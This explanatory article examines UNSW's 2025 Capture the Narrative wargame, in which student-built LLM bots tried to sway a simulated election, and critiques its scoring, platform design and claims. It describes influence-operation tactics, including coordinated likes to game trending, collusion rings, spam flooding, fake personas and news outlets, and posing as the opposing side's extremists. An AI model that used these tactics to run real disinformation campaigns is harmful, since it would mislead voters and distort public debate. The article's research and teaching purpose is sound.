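# The UNSW social media wargame on AI bots and elections

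## What the wargame was and who ran it

Capture the Narrative was a four-week contest in which teams of Australian university students built AI bots to sway a simulated election. Researchers at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales) ran it in September and October 2025 on Legit Social, a social media platform they built for the game. Two fictional candidates, the left-leaning Victor Hawthorne and the right-leaning Marina Castillo, competed for the presidency of Kingston, an invented South Pacific country. The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens driven by large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to produce text. The students' bots wrote just over seven million posts, about 60% of everything on the platform, and Hawthorne won. When the organisers reran the election without the bots' posts, Castillo won.

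The organisers concluded from this that the bots had changed the result. They made the claim in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, and Open Forum reprinted it as *Capturing the narrative* (2026). The organisers call the game "rare, measurable evidence" that small teams with consumer-grade AI can flood a platform and even swing an election, though this election was simulated. The margin was thin both with and without the bots. UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025) gives Hawthorne 51.28% of the vote with them and Castillo 50.5% without them.

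### The game in outline

The game imitates an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does. Such operations often spread misinformation (false or misleading content) and disinformation (such content spread on purpose). On Legit Social, student teams ran the operations through player bots, automated accounts that could post, reply, like and follow but not vote. Only the simulated voters could vote. The organisers call them NPCs, or non-player characters, a video game term for characters that no player controls. A simulated voter read posts, sometimes wrote its own, and could change its opinions or preferred candidate in response to what it read. A trending algorithm picked which posts and hashtags everyone saw on the platform's homepage, so teams competed for places there.

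The organisers assigned each team to one of the two candidates and gave it two scores. The story score was based on changes in simulated voters' opinions after they read the team's posts. The engagement score was based on likes, reposts and appearances on the homepage. Both scores were separate from the election result, so a team could score well even if its candidate lost, as happened in this wargame. UNSW reports that only one of the four top-scoring teams, which went through to a final in Sydney, had supported Hawthorne.

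To measure the bots' effect on the vote, the organisers re-ran the simulated election without any of the teams' content. They put the swing, the difference in one candidate's vote share between the original election and the re-run, at 1.78 percentage points.

The contest was also a teaching exercise. Its organisers hoped that students who had produced fake content would get better at spotting it. Psychologists call this inoculation, the idea that practice with weakened manipulation should make people better at resisting it. However, students in the 2025 round practised only attack, as there was no blue team, the security industry's term for players who try to find and stop the attackers.

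### Organisers and timeline

Hammond Pearce led the competition and Rahat Masood co-led it. Both are senior lecturers in UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering, as is Alexandra Vassar, who wrote the Conversation article and a later research paper with them. The school ran the contest with the UNSW Institute for Cyber Security. Prize money and development support came from M&C Saatchi World Services, part of an international advertising group, and from Day of AI Australia, which runs AI education for schools. A later Day of AI Australia contest, *On the Fence*, uses a similar format for students in school years 7 to 10, who deploy AI agents in a debate about health information on a fictional platform. Its dates are 2 to 13 November 2026.

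The organisers knew what they wanted the contest to show before it began. When UNSW's *Groundbreaking competition shines spotlight on social media manipulation* announced it in August 2025, Pearce said, "We want people to see how easy it is to do this." That is a reasonable aim for a course in digital literacy, but it means the contest began as a demonstration. The published accounts of its outcome come from the organisers and their university.

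Play ran from 19 September to 17 October 2025. On 31 October the four finalist teams presented their work to judges from Microsoft, M&C Saatchi and Day of AI Australia. The judges gave the A$5,000 first prize to CtN_QUT, four master's students from Queensland University of Technology who had come fourth on points and had switched their focus to undecided voters in the last week. UNSW's November reports on the final already included the outcome of the re-run. The Conversation article was published on 16 January 2026, a month after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and opened with AI-made falsehoods that circulated afterwards.

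In July 2026, Vassar, Masood and Pearce published the research paper *On Capturing the Narrative*. It describes the platform, the scoring and two surveys of the students, but does not report who won the election. The finding that made the news therefore rests on a few figures in university news items and one article for general readers, with no published method for outsiders to check.

### The capture-the-flag model

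The name plays on "capture the flag", a contest long used to teach computer security. In *Inside the cyber competition that trains students*, Mackey-Laws (2025) explains that participants break into deliberately weakened systems and earn points for each hidden "flag" they bring back. The weaknesses are technical, and UNSW's *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025) lists injected database commands, misconfigured servers and insecure applications. Pearce and colleagues kept the rival teams, the points and the isolated practice environment, but made the target a public instead of a vulnerable server.

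That substitution makes scoring harder. A flag is a string of characters that a team either has or does not have, but when someone changes their mind, nothing shows whose post persuaded them. The organisers therefore had to devise a rule for assigning credit.

It also affects what a win can prove. Nobody takes a captured flag as evidence about the security of real banks, since the organisers planted the flaw. The people who ran the contest likewise decided how readily the simulated voters would change their minds. The students' success is good evidence that a small team can build and run such a campaign, but much weaker evidence of how well the campaign would work on real people.

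### How many took part

Published participation figures range from 42 to 108 teams. Vassar and colleagues report 108 teams from 18 universities, and Pearce said at the time of the final that more than 100 teams had registered. Mackey-Laws reports "more than 75 teams" from the same 18 universities. At the end of the game, the organisers counted 277 students signed up and 42 teams on the scoreboard.

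These figures most likely describe successive stages, with 108 teams registering, somewhat more than 75 doing something on the platform, and 42 getting as far as scoring. The middle figure is the least certain because no source defines "taking part". The figure of 277 students best fits the registered teams, at between two and three students per team.

The seven million posts average about 65,000 per team across the 108 registered teams, but closer to 168,000 if the 42 teams on the scoreboard wrote nearly all of them. In that case, the campaign looks like the work of a few dozen very busy groups. Organizers of a similar event can also expect to lose well over half of their teams between registration and the scoreboard.

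### The "world-first" claim

Claims that the wargame was the first of its kind vary in strength. In its August 2025 announcement, UNSW advertised "the world's first (simulated) social media manipulation competition". The January article made a narrower claim, that this was the first social media wargame in which students build AI bots to influence a fictional election. Its headline, preserved in Glasswings' *World-first social media wargame reveals how AI bots can swing elections* (2026), dropped most of those qualifications. The July paper does not claim that the wargame was the first.

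Contests in manipulating social media go back at least to early 2011, when a research group called the Web Ecology Project held one on the real Twitter. *When social bots attack* (Wagner, Mitter and colleagues, 2012) describes how three teams used bots to target 500 users who did not know about the contest. The organisers had chosen these users for their interest in cats. A team earned one point when a target followed its lead bot and three when a target replied to, mentioned or retweeted it. The bots ran for two weeks without human help, apart from one day in the middle when teams could change their code. By the end, 202 of the 500 users had interacted with a bot at least once.

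The winning bot posed as James M. Titus, a cat lover from New Zealand, and scored 701 points, while its rivals scored 183 and 170. Members of the winning team describe what happened in *Socialbots*, by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis (this is Ian Pearce, not the UNSW organiser). The third-placed team used an account to warn the targets that James behaved like a bot. The winners thought the warnings helped their team more than they hurt it, because users asked James whether he was a bot, and each question scored three points. A scoring rule that counts replies also counts suspicious ones, and any engagement score has the same problem.

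Later in 2011 some of the same people ran a further experiment on Twitter. They observed 2,700 users for 33 days as a baseline, then released nine bots among them for 21 days to get the users to connect with one another. New connections rose by about 43%, and the first analysis credited the bots. Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013) re-examined the data in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*, looking at what preceded each new connection between users who had not already been in direct contact. A bot's recommendation alone preceded fewer than 7% of these connections, and bots and humans together preceded another 6%. Half had no traceable cause. The experimenters could not control what else changed while the bots ran, so comparing before and after could not establish what caused the increase. UNSW's organisers controlled their whole platform and could remove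 the bots' posts for a re-run, which is an advantage over the 2011 design, although the re-run has its own difficulties.

Simulated platforms had also been used before. In February and March 2015 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held a four-week contest on a synthetic version of Twitter with its own programming interface. The task was the reverse of UNSW's. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) reports that six teams searched for 39 bots spreading pro-vaccination sentiment, hidden among 7,038 accounts and about four million tweets. Teams gained a point for each bot found, lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess, and earned a bonus for finishing early. The company Sentimetrix won, finding all 39 bots in 40 guesses, 12 days before the contest was due to end.

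The data came from another contest, in autumn 2014, in which teams had run influence bots against anti-vaccine activists on the real Twitter. DARPA's contestants were searching recorded data, so the bots could not adapt once spotted and there was no audience left to persuade. Still, the challenge tested the defensive skill that UNSW's first round left out.

In February 2020, First Draft, a research group that trained people to handle disinformation, ran an election exercise in New York for about 70 journalists, students and media workers. They worked in mock newsrooms with imitations of Twitter and Facebook. *When a Journalist Becomes a Disinformation Agent*, in Scientific American, is editor Jen Schwartz's account of deciding to run her newsroom as a propaganda outlet. Her team used an unconfirmed report of a gunman at a polling place to frighten voters into staying home, and she judged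 that it worked. The players wrote their posts by hand, without bots, and First Draft's staff controlled the platforms, adding eight "chapters" of prepared material to what the players wrote. The exercise had no electorate whose votes could be counted.

In July 2020 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a US group that studies foreign interference, ran a three-hour online exercise for 14 experts about a leaked video that surfaces 15 days before a presidential election. The experts played the National Security Council, Facebook's leadership and a campaign staff. The exercise tested whether such institutions would share information in a crisis, and mostly they did not. It did not include bots or simulated voters.

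Research simulations had also used LLM-driven voters before 2025. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024) simulated an election with up to 100 such voters on a social media platform where a malicious agent was active. *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (2025) introduced a simulator of influence and counter-influence "in a wargame setting". Outside teams did not compete in either one.

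Each part of Capture the Narrative had a precedent, but the combination was new. For four weeks, dozens of rival student teams ran LLM bots live against thousands of LLM voters, who then held an election that the organisers could repeat without the bots. None of the earlier exercises did that, so the January article's careful wording is accurate. The headline's "world-first social media wargame" is not, because First Draft's players had fought over an election on a mock Twitter more than five years earlier. The August advertisement's claim depends entirely on the bracketed word "simulated", without which the 2011 contest has a better claim. The bots in that contest targeted real people, 202 of whom responded. UNSW had good ethical reasons not to do the same, but its design leaves open whether real people would respond as the simulated voters did.

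## Building the platform and the simulated voters

The organisers built nearly every part of Capture the Narrative themselves, including the social network, the news websites and the software that ran the simulated population, so they could tune all of it. The outcome therefore depends on settings they chose, and on some far more than others.

### Legit Social and its programming interface

Legit Social resembles early Twitter and Bluesky. Users write short posts, share media and links to news stories, like and repost each other's posts, and reply in threaded comments. Simulated voters, player bots and the students' own accounts all looked like ordinary users, each with a profile and a posting history.

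Teams ran their bots through a public application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets a program do what a person would do by clicking. Vassar and colleagues also supplied a Python template, so teams could start from working code. Each team could run up to 40 bots. If all 108 registered teams had used their full allowance, 4,320 bots would have been trying to persuade 4,000 voters.

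Neither the research paper nor the university's news items describe any moderation or bot detection on Legit Social. Real operators have to create accounts that pass a platform's checks and replace those that fail. The students apparently didn't have to do this, so their campaigns were easy to run partly because the interface was open.

The trending algorithm was easy to manipulate. Pearce told Mackey-Laws that one team got a post to the top of the trending page by having one bot publish it and its other 39 bots like it within minutes. Thirty-nine likes is about 1% of the number of voters. The algorithm evidently discounted likes from coordinated accounts too little, if at all, to prevent this.

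A place on the homepage was valuable because nobody could have read more than a small fraction of the platform. If seven million posts were 60% of the content, the total was about 11.8 million, or some 420,000 a day. If voters and other organiser-run characters wrote nearly all the remaining 4.7 million items, each averaged about 42 a day. A voter who read 100 posts a day would have seen one in every 4,200, so what they saw depended heavily on how the platform chose posts to show. A different way of choosing them could have produced a different campaign from the same bots.

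### The news sites and the seven special characters

Alongside Legit Social, Kingston had two news websites, the Daily Kingston and the Kingston Herald, and a campaign website for each candidate. The organisers created seven special characters with more visibility and more abilities than an ordinary voter: two journalists, two opinion columnists, the candidates Hawthorne and Castillo, and the outgoing president. LLMs drove all seven, with model configurations that differed by role.

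The journalists searched Legit Social for material, and they and the columnists wrote partly about what they found there. Voters read the news sites as well as their feeds, so a player bot's claim could reach a voter through a news story even if that voter had never seen the original post. The organisers also held debates and weekly opinion polls, which gave the press and the public something to react to besides the bots.

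This arrangement is more realistic than a bare social network, but it makes influence harder to trace. A news story based on a team's posts may sway a voter who never read those posts. Removing the bots' posts would also change the news, because the journalists would have different posts to write about.

### One voter, from profile to ballot

Consider Tomasi, an invented voter. His details and the events below are made up, but the steps follow the description by Vassar and colleagues.

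Tomasi starts as a profile of about 40 attributes. Some are demographic, such as age, gender, family, employment and economic position. Others are his starting opinions on controversial and uncontroversial issues and his initial political alignment. According to UNSW, the attributes even included pet ownership, and the organisers used AI to turn the profiles into people with backstories and opinions. Tomasi is a 58-year-old ferry mechanic with a modest income, two grown children and a dog. He leans slightly to the right and prefers Castillo.

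A finite-state machine determines what Tomasi does next. It is a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by set rules. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked, and a coin unlocks it while a push locks it again. Tomasi's states include browsing his feed, reacting to a post, writing a post and reading the news. The machine selects the activity, and an LLM writes the text. This makes a population of thousands manageable because the LLM does not have to plan each voter's activities.

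Suppose the machine puts Tomasi in the browsing state, and his feed contains a player bot's post claiming that Castillo would close the ferry workshops. The machine moves him to the reacting state, and the LLM uses his persona to write a doubtful reply. After each interaction, a probabilistic update function, on which the whole exercise depends, determines whether and how Tomasi's internal state changes. It can alter his opinion on an issue, his political beliefs or his preferred candidate. Chance plays a part, so the same voter could read the same post in two runs of the simulation and change in only one.

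This time Tomasi's opinion of Castillo's transport policy falls, but he still prefers her. Two days later the simulation has him read a Kingston Herald column that repeats the claim about the workshops. The update function runs again, and his preference switches to Hawthorne. Unless something he reads later switches it back, he votes for Hawthorne at the end of the game.

### Why the update rule matters most

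The update function sets how easily a voter can be swayed. Suppose that every pro-Hawthorne post has the same small chance, p, of converting a Castillo voter who reads it, and that nothing converts the voter back. After n posts, the chance that the voter has switched is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a voter who reads 100 such posts, that chance is about 1% if p is one in 10,000, nearly 10% if p is one in 1,000, and 63% if p is one in 100. The bots, their posts and the feed are the same in all three cases, and the only difference is the value of p that the designer sets in the code.

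The real function is surely more complicated, but the designers still had to choose its numbers, and they had a reason to make the voters persuadable because they were building a game. If hardly anyone in Kingston had changed their mind, the opinion-based score would have barely moved for four weeks, and the students would have had little to learn from.

A rule that makes voters easy to sway does not by itself determine which candidate wins. The organisers assigned teams alternately to the two campaigns, and nothing in the published description suggests that the function favoured either candidate. In the simplest case, a higher p makes both sides more effective and widens any gap between them. The size of the result would then depend on p, but its direction would depend on other factors, such as the voters' starting opinions, the skill and effort of the teams on each side, or a political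 lean in the LLMs.

The function's inputs matter as much as its numbers. If it responded mainly to exposure, a thousand dull posts would automatically beat ten good ones. If it also accounted for how convincing a post was, better writing would have had more influence. UNSW says it found that quantity can rival quality in gaining influence, but without the function, readers can't tell whether that result reflects how persuasion works or how the simulation was coded.

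Vassar and colleagues also state that the simulated voters could change their views only through content and events inside the simulation. Tomasi never loses his job, argues with his daughter over dinner or notices that the workshops are still open. Anything that could change his mind reaches him through media that the bots could flood or that journalists could fill with what the bots had written. Real voters have other sources of information, which would presumably dilute the effect of the same campaign.

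### What the published description leaves out

The paper is a short account for computing teachers who might run something similar, and it serves that purpose reasonably well. It is not enough to reproduce the election or to test how sensitive the result was to the design. For that, an outsider would need several things that it does not contain:

- The names, versions and settings of the LLMs. Two models given the same profile and the same post may react differently.
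- The update function's probabilities and inputs, including whether committed supporters resisted more than undecided voters and whether opinions drifted back over time.
- How much each voter read, and how much of it came from player bots. Bots wrote 60% of the content, but their share of what voters actually saw could have been much higher or lower.
- The rules for ordering a voter's feed, the pattern of who followed whom, and the trending formula.
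- The rules for moving between states, which set how often a voter was active and how time was divided between the news and Legit Social.
- The number of voters who began on each side or undecided, and the step that turned a stored preference into a vote.

The organisers must have held at least some of this information, because their scoring system credited every team whose posts a voter had read since that voter's last update, which required a record of who had read what. Even a summary of that record, such as the average number of bot posts each voter read, would make the reported effect much easier to interpret.

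A version for schools shows that some details are easy to disclose. In Win the Farm, which Day of AI Australia and UNSW based on the same format, students aged 12 to 16 configured bots to sway an election between Hetty the Hen and Napoleon the Pig. According to Google Cloud's promotional case study, *Day of AI Australia*, Google's open Gemma models wrote the posts, a related model called ShieldGemma screened them, and Gemini produced the characters' backstories. The most important setting, how the animals' votes were determined, is also missing from this account.

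### Two simulators with published rules

Other researchers have described their update rules more fully. The simulator in *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (March 2025) uses LLMs only for the two campaigners, a red agent that spreads misinformation and a blue agent that counters it. The public is a network of "green nodes", which are simple rule-based individuals. The user picks the LLMs and can upload or generate a network.

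Each node's opinion on a topic can be a number between 0 and 1. Nodes influence each other according to the Deffuant model, a standard model of how opinions spread, which has two main settings. The confidence bound, ε, is the largest difference in opinion at which two nodes still influence each other. The convergence parameter, μ, sets how far they then move toward each other. For example, if two neighbours hold opinions of 0.40 and 0.55, with ε at 0.2 and μ at 0.5, both move to 0.475. If ε is 0.1 instead, they are too far apart and neither moves. The designer therefore decides how readily the simulated voters change their opinions, and anyone can try other values.

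The campaigners' broadcasts work differently. Each LLM assigns a potency score to its own message, and the score affects how far the nodes shift. The blue agent has a limited budget, and stronger messages use up more of it. The red agent has no budget, but its strong messages incur a penalty, especially when aimed at nodes already aligned with blue. The run ends when one side wins a majority or after a fixed number of rounds. Letting a model rate its own propaganda is a weakness, because a model that scores its messages too high will also appear to persuade more people. The green nodes also have no life stories and write nothing, so the design cannot show how a false claim changes as people retell it.

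Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, describe a simulator much closer to Legit Social. LLM-driven "civilians" use a simulated platform on which "operators" run an influence campaign, and a hidden manager sends the operators guidance. The campaign passes through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. The researchers measure attitudes, such as trust in public institutions, on a scale from 0 to 10. When a civilian encounters a post and the encounter qualifies for measurement, a separate LLM call judges the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and a fixed formula then calculates the change in attitude:

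Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is the judged persuasiveness of the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is a weight for how readily that civilian updates. The factor r shrinks, down to a set minimum, when the civilian has seen the same item before. λ is how quickly the attitude in question can change, d is the direction of the post, and γ is the judge's confidence in its reading.

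As an invented example, a hostile post about public institutions might have a persuasiveness of 0.6, a source trust of 0.5, an update rate of 0.2 and a judge's confidence of 0.8, with the two weights at 1 and the direction at −1. The formula gives −0.048, so a civilian's trust would drop from 6 to 5.952. Doubling λ would double the drop. The designer has as much influence over the result as at UNSW, but here a critic can identify the factor through which the designer exerts it.

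For their main results, Olejnik and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that were set up identically except that only one included the campaign. Each run had 10,000 civilians, and the campaign runs added 1,000 operators. They ran 13 pairs for each of two campaigns. One campaign tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other tried to lower trust in public institutions. Compared with the runs without operators, average attitudes moved in the intended direction by 0.130 points for Russia, 0.132 for insects and 0.336 for institutions. These shifts are small on a 10-point scale but statistically clear.

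In the records behind those averages, 90.4% of the measured exposures in the campaign against institutions changed a civilian's attitude, compared with 33.5% for Russia and 29.3% for insects. A public that shifts, even slightly, after nine in ten relevant exposures is very impressionable. UNSW has published no comparable figure for Kingston. The researchers insist that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

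### What scale, logging and the feed gain and cost

IO Factory's largest run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. A larger electorate makes the result less dependent on individual luck, since one voter is worth 0.025 percentage points among 4,000 but only 0.001 among 100,000. It also needs more computing power, because the simulation calls an LLM for each action and each judgement. Olejnik and colleagues ran the largest version only to show that the system could run at that scale, and relied on the repeated runs of 10,000 for their evidence. That was sensible, partly because voters driven by the same model share its quirks, so extra voters add less variety than their number suggests. The reported runs used one model, Gemma 4 31B, and the researchers warn that results may differ with others.

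Legit Social had fewer voters than IO Factory, but it had human opponents. IO Factory's operators choose from a list of actions permitted in each phase, which makes runs comparable but leaves less room for surprise. The students in Legit Social found tricks that a designer might not have thought to include, such as using their own likes to push a post up the trending page, but their four-week competition can't be replayed 13 times.

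Detailed logs let researchers trace how an effect came about, for example by separating agents whom the campaign persuaded directly from those persuaded by other agents. The simulator in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) records every exposure in an agent's feed, the agent's stated reasoning, its action and the result of each check on its beliefs. In IO Factory's records, civilians wrote about Russia roughly three times as often as about eating insects, although the two attitudes shifted by almost the same amount. Even in a simulation, then, how much people talk about a subject is a poor guide to how far their views have moved, and the seven million posts on Legit Social are not in themselves evidence of persuasion.

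Logging takes little storage. If each of Kingston's voters had read 100 posts a day, a complete reading record would have about 11 million entries, slightly fewer than the number of posts. Deciding what to publish is harder, because a full record of which messages worked on whom could help a real propagandist. The March 2025 simulator's developers withheld their detailed prompts for a similar reason. Publishing exposure counts and update probabilities is much less risky than publishing the messages.

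The choice of feed involves a trade-off between running a good contest and getting results that generalise. Legit Social's single homepage made all the teams compete for the same space and showed students clearly why visibility mattered. But a trick that worked on the trending algorithm affected the whole electorate at once, and the organisers have published results for only one set of feed rules. IO Factory lets researchers change the follower network and the feed while keeping the campaign the same, though Olejnik and colleagues leave a systematic comparison for future work. In the March 2025 simulator, the campaigners broadcast to the network without competing for a place in anyone's feed, which is simple to analyse but removes the problem that occupied most of UNSW's teams.

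An organiser can also limit posts before they reach the feed. Win the Farm processed bot activity every ten minutes and screened each post before showing it. Google Cloud reports that its more than 350 teams produced about 120,000 posts, or roughly 340 per team, compared with an average of 65,000 per registered team on Legit Social. The later school contest from Day of AI Australia allows each team at most three AI agents. Such limits make an exercise cheaper and easier to supervise, and they give students more reason to care about what each post contains. However, students no longer see a few dozen teams write most of what appears on a network.

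## Setting the rules and the scoring, and how the teams played

The rules of Capture the Narrative limited how many accounts a team could run, but no published rule limited how much those accounts could post. Both of the organisers' scores ended up rewarding quantity. Vassar and colleagues blame the engagement score for this, but the story score, which they had meant to reward persuasion, had the same fault.

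### Sides, accounts and prizes

Assigning teams alternately gave the two candidates about the same number of teams at the start, but it could not make the two sides equally skilled or persistent. The organisers have not published how many of the 42 teams that reached the scoreboard worked for each candidate, or how many posts each side wrote, so Hawthorne's bots may simply have outnumbered Castillo's.

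Vassar and colleagues put the limit at 41 accounts per team, one that the students ran by hand and up to 40 player bots. Bots had to be banned from voting because, if every team had run all 40, they would have outnumbered the simulated voters and could have decided the election without persuading anyone.

The organisers told teams to take control of the narrative, by spreading stories that helped their candidate and suppressing those that helped the other, and to get the highest score they could. In August UNSW had promised points for engagement and for "successfully amplifying and suppressing target messages", but neither of the scores the organisers later described gave points for suppression. A team could suppress an opponent's message only by crowding it out with its own posts, so even the goal of suppression favoured flooding.

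First prize was A$5,000, second A$2,500 and third A$1,500. Throughout the four weeks, a public leaderboard showed each team's two scores and its rank. Some teams used it to see how their tactics were working and changed them in response.

### The story score

The story score was the primary measure. Suppose that Tomasi, the invented ferry mechanic, has read posts from five teams since the simulation last updated his opinions. One team posted a careful argument about port wages, and the other four posted slogans that he ignored. If he now switches from Castillo to Hawthorne, the system credits all five teams. It would also credit all five if he kept his candidate but changed his opinion on a political issue that the organisers tracked.

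As described, the rule credits teams for posts a voter read before changing his support, whether or not those posts influenced him. Vassar and colleagues also don't mention checking whether the change favoured the team's candidate. Their rule would therefore credit a Castillo team whose post Tomasi had read just before he abandoned Castillo. The code may have been stricter, but if it was not, a team could have climbed the leaderboard while its candidate lost votes.

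Changes close to election day earned more points than earlier ones, because the organisers wanted to reflect the importance of late campaigning. They have not published the weights. A steep enough weighting would have let a team make up for three poor weeks with one good one, and made the last days the best time to flood the platform.

Teams could also earn story points without changing any voter's mind. After each weekly poll, every team working for the leading candidate received a boost, even if it had done little to produce the lead. Pearce has said that the voters began evenly split between the two parties, so an early lead could have been tiny or the result of sampling error. Because the boost went to a whole side, it would have changed how Hawthorne teams ranked against Castillo teams without separating good campaigns from bad ones on the same side. The organisers have not published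 the poll results, but if Castillo led for much of the campaign, that would help explain why three of the four top-scoring teams supported the losing candidate.

Teams also earned extra story points when a simulated journalist or columnist quoted or highlighted their posts. This was probably the cleverest part of the scoring, because it rewarded teams for setting the agenda outside the feed. But the journalists found their material on Legit Social, so a team that posted more there gave them more to choose from.

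### The engagement score

The engagement score counted likes and reposts, with extra weight for posts that reached the homepage. It did not measure whether anyone's opinion had changed, because the organisers wanted to imitate the incentives of real platforms, which reward attention regardless of its effect.

The published description does not exclude likes from player bots. One team had a single bot post and its other 39 bots like the post. If those likes counted, the team could score without any simulated voter liking the post. It would have earned points for the 39 likes and more for reaching the homepage. It probably would have earned story points too, because many voters would have read the homepage post before their next change of opinion.

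The competition score combined the two measures, but the organisers have not said how much each one counted. UNSW mentioned only points for "engagement within the platform" in explaining how the finalists qualified. That may be loose wording in a news item, but if it is accurate, teams reached the final on engagement alone and persuasion did not count.

### Why volume paid even in the story score

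Suppose that a simulated voter reads 20 posts between one opinion update and the next, and that the platform picks them at random from everything on it. If a team wrote a share s of all posts, the chance that none of the 20 is its own is (1 − s)²⁰. The chance that at least one is its own, which is all the team needs for credit, is therefore

1 − (1 − s)²⁰

A team with 1% of the posts will have at least one post among the 20 about 18% of the time, and a team with 10% will have one there about 88% of the time. If voters change their minds 1,000 times, the first team gets credit for about 182 changes and the second for about 878. Both teams would get this credit even if neither had persuaded anyone.

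The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many teams shared the credit for each change of mind. If the 42 teams on the scoreboard had split the bots' 60% of the content equally, each would have produced 1.4% of the posts and received credit for about 25% of all changes. On average, ten or eleven teams would have shared the credit for each change, and if the two sides had equal numbers of teams, about half of those would have been working for each candidate. A team that doubled its output would have received credit for about 44% of changes.

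These figures rest on an invented number, 20, and on several simplifying assumptions. The calculation counts all changes equally, gives full credit to every team that appears, and ignores the direction of the change. Most importantly, it assumes that voters read at random, whereas Legit Social had a homepage and accounts that people followed. A team that was good at getting onto the homepage could reach many voters with few posts, although each extra post gave it another chance of getting there.

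If voters read much more than 20 posts between updates, volume matters less because nearly every team gets credit for nearly every change. At 200 posts, even the team with 1% of the content appears 87% of the time. The score is then of little use for judging any team.

Better writing could still earn a team more credits under this rule. Suppose the team with 1% of the posts wrote so well that a voter who had read one was twice as likely to change. It would collect about 364 credits instead of 182, slightly more than the 332 it could get by doubling its number of posts. But a student can double a bot's output by changing a setting, which isn't possible for its persuasiveness. Rivals would also collect credit for the extra changes, because their posts would have reached many of the same voters. The team with 10% of the content would have reached them 87% of the time.

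### How much the bots posted

The teams' bots made 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of all content. If 42 teams each ran 40 bots for 28 days, each bot averaged roughly 150 posts a day, or one every ten minutes. If all 108 registered teams had used their full allowance of 40 bots, the average would be 58 a day. The organisers have not published post counts by team, so the distribution behind these averages is unknown.

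In Boyd's 2026 interview *Dr. Hammond Pearce*, for the West Australian radio station RTRFM, Pearce gave a far higher rate, saying that the player bots posted dozens of times a minute. Single bots cannot typically have posted that fast. If a whole team had posted 24 times a minute without a break, it would have written about 970,000 posts in four weeks, and seven such teams would account for almost the entire total. The description could fit short bursts or a handful of very busy teams.

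The interview also makes the other 40% of the content hard to explain. Pearce told Boyd that the simulated voters posted sparingly, as people do, and suggested that people post once or twice a day. At two posts a day, 4,000 voters would have written 224,000 posts in four weeks, about 2% of everything on the platform. That would leave about 4.5 million items with no obvious source. The voters may have posted much more than people do, or the organisers' "content" may include reposts and other activity. Until the organisers publish a breakdown, the count of bot posts is more trustworthy than the percentage.

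According to Pearce, player bots produced almost all of the most visible posts and spent much of their time arguing with bots from the other side, while the simulated voters had little chance to contribute. This is plausible given the trending algorithm, and teams could be expected to play this way because attention from another team's bot was worth as much as attention from a voter.

### What the students planned and what they did

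Before the competition, 59 (24.3%) of the students who answered a question about strategy said they had one, and 42 of them described it. After the competition, 44 students described what they had done. Vassar and colleagues sorted both sets of descriptions into themes. One description could fit several themes, so the counts add up to 61 before play and 51 after it.

| Stage | Theme | Students |
|---|---|---|
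| Before (42 answers) | General or educational aims, such as gaining AI experience | 17 |
| Before | Technical optimisation | 14 |
| Before | Getting as much attention as possible | 11 |
| Before | Building credible personas or news outlets | 9 |
| Before | Psychological manipulation | 5 |
| Before | Stirring up conflict | 5 |
| After (44 answers) | Automated posting systems | 9 |
| After | Different roles for different bots | 8 |
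| After | Copying trending content | 8 |
| After | Dividing research and technical work within the team | 8 |
| After | Turning to spam | 7 |
| After | Appealing to or flooding simulated voters | 7 |
| After | Fake personas and narratives | 4 |

Several students planned to build up a moderate persona or a reliable-looking news outlet and introduce political content only later. Others wanted to pose as extremist supporters of the opposing candidate to discredit that side. By the end, the students' descriptions focused more on how they produced content. Some teams had divided their bots into "attractors", which drew attention, and "boosters", which amplified the attractors. Others fed current posts or news to an LLM so that its output would match what was already popular.

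Subtracting one half of the table from the other would be wrong because the themes and the respondents differ. Only 83 students completed the survey after the competition, compared with 256 before it, and those who stayed were presumably keener than those who left. Students also answered individually, so two teammates could have described the same campaign.

The clearest evidence of a change in strategy comes from seven students who said they had planned subtle, coherent influence but turned to spam when they saw that the platform rewarded volume. But they were only seven of 44 students (16%), so the survey does not establish the claim in Vassar and colleagues' abstract that most teams prioritised high-volume posting over nuanced influence. Post counts for each team could settle the question, and the organisers almost certainly have them.

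The scores were probably not the only reason for the spam. Vassar and colleagues suggest that students were more willing to use such tactics because nothing real was at stake. Posting also took little effort, and there is no sign that bots could lose their accounts for posting too much.

### What seemed to work

The organisers are most confident about the success of tactics that made posts more visible. Mackey-Laws reports that getting a post to trend quickly mattered more than polishing it, and that teams coordinated comments, likes and reposts to make posts trend. Some teams cooperated with one another and set up shared servers. Pearce described "collusion rings" whose members boosted each other's posts, and one team that rented servers in Singapore and followed its bots' progress by phone.

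The scoring gave credit to every team whose content a voter had read, so one team could gain without another losing. Two teams could have benefited from boosting each other even if they supported different candidates, though no published account describes such an alliance.

Of these tactics, the burst of 39 likes has the strongest evidence, because Pearce described a specific action and its result. The organisers have published nothing on whether the voters who then saw the post changed their minds.

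Masood observed that some teams gained influence by posting while others were offline. The worked example supports this. If half of the competing posts disappear for a few hours, a team's share of the content rises from 1% to almost 2%, and the chance that at least one of its posts is among a voter's 20 rises from 18% to 33%. That would raise the team's story score regardless of the quality of its posts. Posting while others are offline is therefore a believable way to score, but there is much less reason to think it persuades voters.

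The effect of negativity is harder to judge. The organisers report that criticism and outrage brought more engagement than praise, and one finalist quoted by Open Forum said, "We needed to get a bit more toxic to get engagement." Yet Pearce also said that most teams avoided hate speech and overtly offensive material. They preferred respectable-looking posts with misleading statistics, or accounts that imitated news outlets. Both descriptions could be true if the typical attack was harsh but polite. The organisers have published no comparison of likes for negative and positive posts, and one would be hard to interpret. When most of the visible activity comes from player bots, an angry post may be popular only because students programmed their bots to respond to anger.

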